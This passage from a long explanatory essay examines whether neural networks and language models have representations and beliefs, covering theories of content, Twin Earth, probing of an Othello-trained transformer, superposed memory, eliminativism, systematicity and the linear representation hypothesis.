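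The two drivers show that a bad map and a bad journey can occur separately, but not that a state could represent the streets without being capable of getting them wrong. The second example even relies on a map that gets them wrong. The point about knowledge isn't decisive either, because a belief that counts as knowledge would still have been false if the facts had been different. It seems better to keep the possibility of error in the definition, and to learn from Yetman that a wrong output is poor evidence of a wrong representation. Herrmann and Levinstein call Harding's third criterion redundant for their purposes, but their standards for belief already include accuracy.

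### What fixes the content

A further question is what determines a state's content, meaning the particular thing it represents. Harding and Yetman both draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who combines ideas from several older theories. In his account, a system performs a task using representations that have exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes.

The first criterion comes from **informational theories**. According to Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state, it is certain to be so. A state therefore can't carry false information, which makes it unclear how it could represent something wrongly. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains Dretske's solution, which is that what a state represents is fixed at the end of a learning period, so the state can later occur when what it represents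 is not so. A neural network's learning period is clearly its training. But while a model trains on text, its states carry information about the text and, through the text, about the world, and Dretske's theory doesn't obviously determine which of these they represent.

According to **teleological theories**, the best known of which is Ruth Millikan's, what an internal state represents depends on its function. Toads have brain cells that respond to small, dark, moving things, and evolution favoured those cells because they helped toads catch flies. Karen Neander thinks the cells represent small, dark, moving things. Others look at what the toad does with the signal and say the cells represent food. A toad that snaps at a lead pellet has misrepresented it on the second view but not on the first.

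Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can meet a teleological condition too, because training resembles selection in favouring weights that lower the error. The dispute about the toad then recurs, because the function of a state that helps to produce "Paris" may be to track a city or merely to predict a word. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model as a whole represents a class of appropriate writing, and the world at most indirectly.

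**Causal theories** explain what a state represents by what causes it. Jerry Fodor held that a person's "cow" state stands for cows because cows cause it. A horse on a dark night may also cause it, but only because cows do, whereas cows would still cause it if horses never did. In a model trained on text, the immediate cause of any state is a string of tokens, and the Eiffel Tower affects the model only through the people who wrote about it. It isn't clear whether, under Fodor's rule, the model's "Eiffel Tower" state would stand for the tower or its name. Fodor also required representations to influence behaviour, much as the second criterion does, and to interact in ways that make sense as reasoning.

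**Conceptual-role theories** derive a state's content from its relations to other states. A state means "north", for example, because of how it functions alongside the states for south, east and west. These theories suit text-trained models best because they don't require any contact with the world. Yetman describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 sixty pairs of numerical colour codes and colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. When Patel and Pavlick rotated the colour space, so that every code had a new name but the colours kept their distances from each other, the score was 36%. GPT-3 had apparently learned how colours are arranged, but an arrangement that works equally well after a rotation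 can't determine which of its regions is red.

### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam argued more generally in 1975 that a system's internal relations don't fix what it represents. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the liquids apart, a person on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would have been in matching internal states when they said "water". Putnam concluded that the person on Earth meant H₂O and his double meant XYZ, and that meaning therefore depends partly on a speaker's surroundings. Philosophers call this view externalism.

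Suppose somebody on each planet trains a language model on everything people there had written by 1750. The two collections of text match token for token, so with the same starting weights and training program, the two models would be identical. If Putnam is right about such cases, their "water" states could still represent different liquids. No probe or intervention could reveal this, because nothing inside the models would differ.

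Harding discusses several replies:

- Pavlick divides content into two parts. Relations inside the model supply one, and causal links to the world supply the reference.
- Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model's words refer because the model belongs to the right sort of linguistic community. Putnam himself couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because other speakers knew the difference. This reply is about a model's words, and an activation inside the model doesn't clearly inherit its content from them.
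- Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the model's task must itself involve the world, and that fine-tuning can give it such a task.

Harding avoids the problem by specifying the task in advance and working mainly with properties of the input, such as grammatical number.

Externalism matters little for explaining what a model writes. Both "water" models would respond identically to every prompt, so the same account of their internal processing would serve for both. But externalism limits what people can learn by examining a network. Although they may find a state with the right role for representing water, they also need to know where the training text came from to say which liquid it represents.

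### A network trained on Othello

The best-studied test case, the board game Othello, largely avoids this difficulty because its only "world" is a board position that follows from the moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Finding the legal moves therefore requires knowing the current colour of every disc, which a list of moves doesn't include.

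Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million such lists of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "E6". The network's only task was to predict the next move, and it received no rules and no picture of a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The game has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues also trained a copy on data that left out every game starting with one of them. Its error rate on the full range of games was only 0.02%, so it can't have relied on memorised games.

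**Information.** Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Non-linear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the worry that a probe this powerful might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training, and work out the board itself. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, which is some evidence against this. If the probe were working out the board itself, it should have done better there, provided that those activations preserve the moves well enough.

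*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when they classified Othello discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, compared with about 75% for black and white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, but a linear probe computes a single weighted sum, which can't switch "black" from meaning "mine" on odd-numbered turns to "yours" on even-numbered ones.

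A linear probe is too simple to apply the rules of Othello to a list of moves, so its success at reading the board from a network's internal state makes it much less likely that the probe itself is working out the board. That success doesn't show that the network did a long computation, though. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer network.

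Both teams tested whether the network uses this information by altering its activations and checking whether its predicted moves changed. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's reading of one square changed. Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the residual stream at each layer, for example in the "mine" direction for that square. In 1,000 test positions, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Without an intervention, the network averaged 2.72 errors per position. Changing a disc from one player's to the other's in the activations reduced this to 0.10, and changing an occupied square to empty reduced a similar baseline to 0.02.

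This is strong evidence that the network uses the information. Harding's test only requires removing the information and observing the damage, but here the interventions changed the network's predictions to fit a different board. The low error counts also suggest that the interventions mostly did not affect other squares, since disturbing them would often have changed which moves were legal. The method worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce.

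**Misrepresentation.** Suppose E6 holds an opponent's disc, but the network predicts a move that would be legal only if the disc were the player's. If the probe reads "mine" for E6, and pushing the activations towards "yours" removes the illegal move, then the network was misrepresenting E6. If the probe correctly reads "yours", the fault is more likely in how the network computes moves from the position. If instead the predicted moves fit the true board but the probe reads "mine", the probe is probably wrong.

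The network trained on random games makes so few mistakes that natural examples of misrepresentation would be rare. They should be easier to find in a second network, which Li and colleagues trained on a much smaller set of championship games and which predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time. The interventions already produce artificial examples, in which the moves so far imply "yours", the altered activations encode "mine", and the network's predictions fit the alteration. These examples satisfy the third criterion because Harding asks only that error be possible in principle.

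### How far the Othello result goes

Nanda and colleagues later found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, and increasingly so as the game goes on. In those cases the network can't be deriving the moves from the complete board. They suggest that it has simpler methods for positions with few empty squares left, most of which are legal moves. But editing the network's representation of the board in late positions still changed the moves as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use the board as well.

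Vafa and colleagues (2024) proposed stricter tests of whether a network has a consistent model of its domain. The tests build on a theorem about formal languages, which implies that two sequences leading to the same state must allow the same continuations. Across games, navigation tasks and logic puzzles, networks that did well on earlier tests varied in how coherent their internal models were.

What the Othello network represents is also not completely settled. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction for "E6 is empty" is nearly the opposite of what attention heads in the first layer write once the token "E6" has appeared. The direction could equally well stand for "nobody has played E6 yet". Apart from the four central squares, which start out full, both descriptions are true in exactly the same positions, so no legal game can distinguish them. A description in terms of tokens is much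 less natural for "mine" and "yours", because a disc's colour depends on all the captures so far. The simplest account of those activations is that they track a disc on a board.

These experiments concern only the current position, so they don't establish that the network represents the rules of Othello. It may know how to follow the rules without representing them.

### Two meanings of "feature"

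Researchers who study the insides of networks usually describe such findings in terms of features, a word they use both for things inside a network and for the things it represents. The philosopher Iwan Williams collects examples in a 2024 essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In an influential 2020 paper on image classifiers, Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", meaning parts of the network. But they also mention neurons that recognise "dog related features", such as heads, which are parts of dogs. In a 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues mostly treat features as properties like the colour red, but sometimes as directions in a network's activation space.

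Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In the Othello network, a direction in activation space is a vehicle, and its content is that a certain disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as the basic units of a network's representations, which makes them vehicles, while Yetman uses "feature" for contents. Researchers who use the word for vehicles don't always mean the same kind. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things researchers call features.

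Confusing the two senses can produce disagreements that aren't real. Two researchers could agree on every measurement of an image classifier but disagree about whether it has a feature for dogs, because one means a pattern in its activations that represents dogs and the other means a single neuron that does. The Othello results might have led to a similar dispute, since Li and colleagues concluded that the network doesn't encode the board in a simple linear form, and Nanda and colleagues concluded that it does. But the first team had looked for directions for "black" and "white", and the second for "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones.

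The same confusion can lead to mistakes about what a network uses. A model may still use the language of a text even if deleting one direction for "this text is in French" makes no difference to its output, because a different vehicle may have the same content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend asking separately what a model represents and which parts of it do the representing. A simple way to do this is to use "feature" only for the property, and to call the vehicle a neuron, a direction or whatever else it is. A feature needn't have its own vehicle, since, as Harding notes, a single pattern of activations can carry information about several properties at once.

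## Distributed representation, and whether it leaves room for separate beliefs

If one pattern of activations can carry information about several properties, and one set of weights can encode many facts, a network may contain nothing that we could single out as its belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works the same way, people don't have beliefs either. Whether that follows depends on what such a network mixes together and how much of it we can still separate.

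### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent a set of things in a network is to give each its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. Language models use both. A token enters the model as a row number in the vocabulary table, which is a local code because no two tokens share a row. The row's contents are a distributed code, in which "Paris" and "Rome" are different patterns over the same 2,880 numbers.

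Local codes are easier to read, but distributed ones make better use of the units. Suppose each unit becomes active whenever a dot falls inside its own circular zone of a plane. Small zones that don't overlap give a local code. One might expect large, overlapping zones to blur the dot's position, but they do the opposite. The set of active units changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and with larger zones a moving dot crosses more edges. For *n* units with zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, Hinton and colleagues derive

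accuracy ∝ *n* × *r*^(*k*−1)

so doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 32 times as accurate. The advantage disappears if there are many dots at once, because each zone then contains several and the active units no longer determine where they are. Feature superposition, the encoding of more properties than a layer has dimensions, likewise works only if few of the properties are present at a time.

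### Hinton's family trees

In early demonstrations of distributed codes, the experimenter usually chose the patterns. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that training could produce them. Hinton drew two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. He could state 104 facts about these people using twelve relationships, such as "father" and "aunt". The network received a person and a relationship and had to activate the unit for each correct answer. Given Colin and "has aunt", for example, it had to activate two units, because Colin has two aunts.

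The inputs were local codes, with one unit for each of the 24 people and each of the 12 relationships, so they contained no information about which people were alike. The 24 person units fed into a group of only six units, so the network could not represent each person with a separate unit there. The relationship units fed into another six. Two further layers, of 12 and six units, led to the 24 output units.

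After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Hinton looked at the weights into the six person units. One unit mainly distinguished the English from the Italians. Another encoded the person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The training facts contained no explicit labels for either generation or branch. No unit encoded sex, probably because each relationship already fixes the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex adds no useful information. Most of the units ignored nationality, so an English person and the corresponding Italian had very similar patterns.

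Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it on the four facts he had left out. It got all four right the first time and three the second. The test was tiny, but a network relying on simple associations between people would have done badly on it. The correct pairs had never occurred together in training, while each person had occurred with others. In every test case the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family.

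It is hard to say where this network stores the fact that Christopher's wife is Penelope. Hinton describes the stored knowledge as "micro-inferences". For example, a unit might become active when the first person is old and the relationship links people of the same age, and then make old people more likely answers. Such a unit helps with many facts but isn't sufficient for any of them. Whether a code is distributed also depends on what it is a code for. The network's code for *people* is distributed, but one of its units comes close to being a local code for *generation*.

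### A memory small enough to work by hand

Distributed activations don't by themselves imply that facts share weights. A network could use distributed patterns for cities and countries and still have a separate unit for each fact, such as a unit that becomes active only for the Paris pattern and then produces the France pattern. Deleting that unit would delete that fact. Superposed storage, in which the same weights hold many facts, is a more serious threat to separate beliefs than distributed activations are, because whatever a network knows while it is idle must be in its weights. Hinton and colleagues say that in such a memory an inactive pattern doesn't exist anywhere. The network can re-create it, but each connection helps to store many patterns, so no pattern is stored in a separate place.

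A memory with eight weights is enough to show how this works. Each city has a key, which is a pattern over four units, and each country has a value, which is a pattern over two:

- Paris: ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
- Rome: ½(1, −1, 1, −1)
- Milan: ½(1, 1, 1, −1)
- France: (1, 1)
- Italy: (1, −1)

To store a fact, we take the outer product of the value and the key, a grid in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number of the value times the *j*th number of the key. For Milan and Italy, the rows of the grid are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Adding up the grids for the three cities gives the weight matrix W:

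(1.5, 0.5, 1.5, −0.5)
(−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5)

To recall a city's country, we multiply W by the city's key and see which country the result matches better. We measure the match by the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

| City | Result | Match with France | Match with Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 |
| Rome | (1.5, −1.5) | 0 | 3 |
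| Milan | (2, −1) | 1 | 3 |

The memory recalls all three facts correctly, although each of the eight weights is a sum of three terms, one from each fact. Nobody could tell by looking at the 1.5 in the corner that it has anything to do with Milan.

We can still remove Milan by subtracting its grid, which changes all eight weights and leaves the rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The key for Milan then yields (1, 0), which matches the two countries equally well, so that fact is gone. The other two facts become cleaner, since the key for Paris now yields (1, 1), which is exactly France, and the key for Rome yields exactly Italy. Superposed storage therefore allows facts to be added and removed one at a time, even though no fact has a separate place.

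### Interference and catastrophic forgetting

The results in the table are not exact because the keys overlap. All three keys have length 1, so when we present one of them, the memory returns

stored value + sum over the other facts of (their value × overlap of their key with this one)

where the overlap is again a dot product. The keys for Paris and Rome have an overlap of 0, and each has an overlap of ½ with the key for Milan. The result for Paris is therefore France plus half of Italy, which is (1, 1) + (0.5, −0.5) = (1.5, 0.5). For Rome, the contribution from Milan happens to help, since both cities are in Italy.

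Hinton and colleagues point out that the same effect is called interference when it does harm and generalization when it is useful. Suppose we give Lyon the key ½(1, 1, −1, 1), which resembles the one for Paris. Nobody has stored anything about Lyon, but the memory returns (0, 1), which matches France. It produces this answer by the same process as the one for Paris, and the output doesn't show which answer was stored and which was a guess. Hinton and colleagues therefore see no sharp line between genuine memory and plausible reconstruction, and they think human memory is similar.

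Keys that don't overlap prevent interference, but then nothing learned about one city carries over to similar cities, and four units have room for only four such keys. The alternative is to give similar things overlapping keys. Hinton and colleagues give the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for apes share a common part, the new fact attaches partly to that part, and the network becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. If the network then learns that gibbons and orang-utans don't, it corrects the weights from the common part, and the fact ends up attached mainly to the part of the pattern peculiar to chimpanzees.

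Training that concentrates on something new can damage what was stored earlier. Suppose we store the fact about Milan three times. The result for Paris is then France plus one and a half times Italy, or (2.5, −0.5), which matches Italy better than France by 3 to 2. The memory now places Paris in Italy, although we stored nothing new about Paris. Researchers call a large-scale loss of this kind **catastrophic forgetting**. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on addition problems involving the number one and then on problems involving two, and it quickly lost the first set. *Perspectives in Memory Research* notes that in memories built from such matrices, interference is worst between related items. Mixing old examples in with the new ones helps a great deal, because each pass then repairs some of the damage. But a person can learn where the car keys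 are without reviewing everything else they know.

### The argument that nobody has beliefs

The ease with which people pick up and lose single beliefs is where Ramsey and colleagues begin. One can set out their argument like this:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as states that are separate from each other, have meanings, and cause behaviour and other beliefs.
2. A network that stores its information in a widely distributed way has no states like that.
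3. If the best theory of human memory contains nothing that we can reasonably identify with beliefs, then there are no beliefs.
4. So if human memory is a network of this kind, nobody believes anything.

Their conclusion is conditional on human memory being such a network, which they don't claim. They say that critics of neural networks might welcome the conclusion as a reason to reject network theories of the mind.

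They call the cluster of properties in the first premise "propositional modularity", and support it with two kinds of example. In the first, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In the second, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and concludes that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is an answer to which belief led him to that conclusion, and it may have been the one about the train alone.

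For the second premise, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had sixteen input units (eight for the animal and eight for the property), four hidden units and one output unit. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Network A also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Many of the weights differed between the two networks, and none of the differences seemed to correspond to the extra belief. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about one sentence played a role in its answer to another. They added that a great many different networks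 could store the information that dogs have fur, and that these have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. If so, "believes that dogs have fur" doesn't name a scientific kind.

The argument applies only to networks proposed as theories of thinking itself, in competition with older theories. If a network only carries out some more orderly process, that process may contain beliefs. Hinton and colleagues recommend viewing networks in this second way. They say it would be wrong to treat distributed representations as an alternative to schemes such as semantic networks, in which each stored proposition has its own node, although they expect such schemes to capture only the coarse features of what the network does.

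### Testing the second premise

The eight-weight memory has superposed storage, so it is a fair test of whether such storage excludes separate beliefs. It passes the test set by Henry's nap, since we can delete the fact about Milan without affecting the others. We can also change that fact alone. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) has an overlap of 1 with the key for Milan and no overlap with the keys for Paris and Rome. Adding the outer product of (−1, 2) and this pattern to W therefore changes the result for Milan to exactly (1, 1), which stands for France, and leaves the other two results as they were. Meng and colleagues made a change of this mathematical form to one matrix of a real language model so that it would place the Space Needle in Paris.

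The memory also handles Clouseau's case fairly well. When we ask about Paris, the fact about Milan contributes half of its value and the fact about Rome contributes nothing. When we ask about Milan, both of the other facts contribute. So it can make sense to say that one stored fact was active in an answer and another was not, though activity comes in degrees.

Ramsey and colleagues foresaw this sort of objection. One critic compared their networks to a word processor, which can delete a sentence cleanly even though it may be scattered over many memory addresses. They conceded that their networks might contain a hidden system of separate encoding and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on the critic. The critic can meet that burden for the hand-built memory.

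Real networks are harder to split into separate facts, for two reasons. First, the weights alone don't determine the split. We could split W into three facts because we had built it from three. After we removed Milan, for example, the remaining matrix was the sum of the grids for Paris and Rome, but it is also the sum of the outer product of (1, 0) with (1, 0, 1, 0) and that of (0, 1) with (0, 1, 0, 1), and neither of those is a fact about a city. To prefer the first description, we have to know which keys the memory will be given. Second, trained networks have several layers with non-linear functions between them. For each training example, the slopes for a weight matrix form an outer product, or a sum of a few, so under the simple update rule the trained matrix is its random starting point plus a very long sum of such terms. But each term depends on the values of all the weights when it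 was computed, so subtracting the terms that came from passages about Milan would not produce the network we would have got by training without those passages.

So the second premise is false as a general claim about superposed storage. It may still be true of particular networks, but that is an empirical question, and Ramsey and colleagues couldn't settle it by noticing that Network A's weights look like a jumble.

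Ramsey and colleagues considered two other proposals, which match the distinction between occurrent and dispositional belief. Some critics identified the belief that dogs have fur with the activations of the four hidden units when the network receives that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues replied that people hold thousands of beliefs at once, for years, while a network has one pattern of activation at a time. Other critics identified the belief with the *disposition* to produce the pattern, which does last. Ramsey and colleagues replied that in a distributed network these dispositions are inseparable, so none of them can act while the others are idle. This second reply repeats their premise of inseparability and is only as strong as that premise. In the small memory, we were able to separate the disposition to answer "Italy" for Milan from the others.

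Their point about scientific kinds is also weaker in the small case. Any memory that uses these codes will output "France" for Paris exactly when the four weights in its second row add up to more than zero, and indefinitely many memories share that simple property. A memory with different codes would need a different sum, though, and the property is little more than the disposition to answer, expressed in arithmetic, which will satisfy someone who takes knowledge to be an ability.

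### Clark, Smolensky and Dennett

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to defend the idea of individual beliefs without looking for them among the weights. He proposed that a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash dials 999 because they believe there has been a crash. They also believe that cats have fur, but would have dialled without that belief. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich objects that this test fails whenever the agent has a second reason that would have had the same effect. If Clouseau hadn't believed that the train was out of service, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. The belief about the train would then fail Clark's test even if it caused his conclusion.

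The eight-weight memory has the same problem. The fact about Rome contributes to the answer for Milan, because without it the match with Italy falls from 3 to 2. But the match with France stays at 1, so the answer doesn't change, and by Clark's test the fact about Rome played no part. Measuring how much a fact contributes works better than asking whether the answer would change without it. Researchers who delete a component of a language model and see no change in its answer could likewise wrongly conclude that the component played no part.

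Paul Smolensky gives a different reason to resist the argument. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he takes the numbers in a network to stand for features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use. He compares older theories of the mind to classical mechanics and network theories to quantum mechanics. By this comparison, statements about beliefs would be good approximations that break down in detail, and beliefs could still exist, just as planets still exist under quantum mechanics. Ramsey and colleagues accept that the move to quantum mechanics may have left the old objects in place, but they think a better comparison is caloric, the fluid that scientists once believed heat to be. Stich had already urged a more radical reading of Smolensky's proposal in a commentary on it, *From connectionism to eliminativism*.

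Dennett (1991) rejects the first premise. In *Two Contrasts*, he regards everyday psychology as more of a craft than a theory, though he agrees that it is open to revision. For an interpretivist like him, an agent can have beliefs even if it has a jumble of weights inside. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* likewise holds that common sense implies little about inner structure and is compatible with almost any kind. But a view that ignores inner structure altogether implies that Block's lookup table has beliefs too.

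Clouseau's case suggests that people do assume something about inner structure, because they readily distinguish the reason someone acted on from a reason they merely had. They assume much less about whether the reasons must be stored in different places, or whether one of them must play no part at all. A version of the first premise that requires only that beliefs contribute by different amounts and can be changed separately seems closer to what people ordinarily assume, and even the small memory would satisfy it.

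Stich himself later lost confidence in the third premise. Whether "common sense is wrong about beliefs" implies "there are no beliefs" depends on how wrong a theory can be before its words refer to nothing. If any mistake is enough, hardly anything in any theory exists. William Lycan goes to the other extreme and would accept that we were wrong about nearly everything to do with beliefs without concluding that they don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues had objected that by this standard phlogiston exists too, and is really oxygen. They looked for a standard in between. Stich came to think that there is no correct standard for such cases, and that "there are no beliefs" is therefore very likely neither true nor false.

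### Systematicity and tensor products

A second challenge to networks concerns how thoughts are related to each other. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, agree that network theories allow for states that represent things, but object that these states have no parts arranged by a syntax, as the words in a sentence are. Anyone who can think that John hit Mary can also think that Mary hit John. If thoughts are like sentences, this **systematicity** is to be expected, because the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different order. But one could easily build a network with a unit for the first thought and none for the second.

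A distributed code doesn't by itself record who did what to whom. If "John hit Mary" activates the patterns for John, hitting and Mary together, the result is indistinguishable from "Mary hit John". Hinton and colleagues discuss the same difficulty, known as the binding problem, for dots in a plane. If one group of units encodes horizontal position and another encodes vertical position, two dots shown together activate two units in each group, and nothing records which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. Hinton's solution was to use separate groups of units for separate roles, so that John as the one who hits has a different pattern from John as the one who gets hit. He acknowledged that this makes it unclear how the network could tell that they are the same John, and proposed a further mechanism to translate between the patterns.

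Smolensky's answer, which he published in 1990, was the tensor product. It uses the same operation as the city memory, with roles in place of cities, but the result is a pattern of activations and not a set of weights. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and let the role of hitter be (0.6, 0.8) and that of victim (0.8, −0.6). To represent "John hit Mary", we add the outer product of John and hitter to that of Mary and victim, which gives the rows

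(1.4, 0.2)
(−0.2, 1.4)

Multiplying this grid by the hitter pattern gives (1, 1), which is John, and multiplying it by the victim pattern gives (1, −1), which is Mary. The grid for "Mary hit John" has the same first row, but its second row is (0.2, −1.4), and the same multiplications give Mary as the hitter. John's pattern is the same whether he is the hitter or the victim, and a network that can build the first grid has what it needs to build the second. The drawback is size, because the number of units is the length of the filler patterns times the length of the role patterns, and it multiplies again with each level of nesting.

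Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that John's pattern isn't really present in the grid, since none of the four numbers belongs to him alone, and that something which isn't present can't cause anything. Ramsey and colleagues relied on a very similar premise, and the arithmetic can be used to answer it in the same way. Replacing John with someone else in the sum changes exactly what comes out for the hitter, so John's pattern does affect the network's response. *Systematicity redux* restates a dilemma from the original challenge that is harder to escape. If a network doesn't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of thought, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a system of sentence-like symbols, it is no alternative to one. But a network that implements such a system could still have structured beliefs.

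Even if a network *can* represent such structures, ordinary training may not lead it to do so. *On being systematically connectionist (1994)* lists half a dozen networks proposed in answer to the challenge and says it was generally unclear whether they met it. *Systematicity* compared networks with human subjects and found that people generalized on the basis of structure alone. In simulations, two widely used kinds of network fell short of human performance, but tensor networks did not.

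More recent results are mixed. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice" and "look and run", and the command "jump" on its own. When asked to "jump twice", the networks succeeded around 1% of the time. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small made-up languages, each with its own words and rules. It combined words in new languages about as systematically as people did, and made some of the same mistakes. So a standard architecture can acquire the skill from suitable practice. This doesn't quite meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a theory on which thought *has* to be systematic, because the same transformer would not have been systematic with different training. But people also get a lot of practice with language, and nobody has shown that they would be systematic without it.

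Large language models can tell "John hit Mary" from "Mary hit John" when the sentence is in the prompt, but they often fail to reverse a fact stored in their weights. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models that they fine-tuned on invented facts in one direction could hardly answer in the other, though the models could reverse the same fact when it was in the prompt. Current models may do better, if only because their training texts state more facts in both directions. The failure makes sense if the weights hold something like the city memory, which turns cities into countries. Storing Rome with Italy adds a route from the key to the value, and a transformer has no means of running the matrix backwards. A person who knew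 that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, and could recall both names, would not normally need to learn separately whose mother she is.

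## Features: knowledge as directions in activation space

We could read the eight-weight memory because we had chosen the patterns for its cities and countries. Nobody chooses the patterns in a trained network, so researchers have to find them. The feature account is the guess that each property a network's activations encode has a direction in activation space, and that the further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. For a model that has just processed "The Eiffel Tower", knowing that the tower is in France would consist in having activations that extend far enough in the direction for being in France. The dot product of that direction with the residual stream measures how far the stream extends along it.

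### Three claims in one hypothesis

Researchers call this guess the **linear representation hypothesis**, but they use the name for at least three different claims:

- **Reading:** a weighted sum of the activations shows how strongly a feature is present.
- **Changing:** adding a suitable vector to the activations changes that feature in the model's output and leaves other features alone.
- **Summing:** the whole activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

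Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive reading from a condition on pairs of words. Consider pairs that differ only in gender, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Each word has a row γ in the model's second vocabulary table. The condition is that the difference between the two rows points in the same direction, g, for every pair. If λ is the final vector at the last position, the formula for the output probabilities gives

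log(p(queen) ÷ p(king)) = λ · γ(queen) − λ · γ(king) = α × (λ · g)

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The same weighted sum, λ · g, therefore shows which way the model leans for every such pair.

Adding a vector v to λ raises this logarithm by α × (v · g). To leave another concept unchanged, v must also have a dot product of zero with that concept's direction, so v usually differs from g. Suppose gender has the direction (1, 0) and language has (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) shifts both readings by 1, while adding (1, −1) shifts the gender reading by 1 and leaves the language reading unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that v and g coincide under a modified dot product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently.

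Training doesn't determine which version is right. If we transformed every λ by some invertible matrix and made the opposite correction to the vocabulary table, the angles between directions would change but all the output probabilities would stay the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

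Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences within word pairs aligned much better than the differences between random words. Their French–Spanish direction also separated random Wikipedia passages in the two languages. When they added the gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" became the most probable next word, and at the strongest setting "king" dropped out of the top five.

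These results concern only the final vector, which the model multiplies directly with the vocabulary table. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the reason as an open problem.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that *all* features are directions, from a weak one, that *some* are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak one can't be refuted because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some". The survey therefore recommends that anyone making such a claim specify the model, the layer, the feature and the inputs, and say whether they mean that the information is present or that the model uses it. An older result shows why the inputs matter. GloVe, an early system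 with one fixed vector per word, solved 75% of the analogies on one test ("man is to woman as king is to what?") but less than 30% on a larger one.

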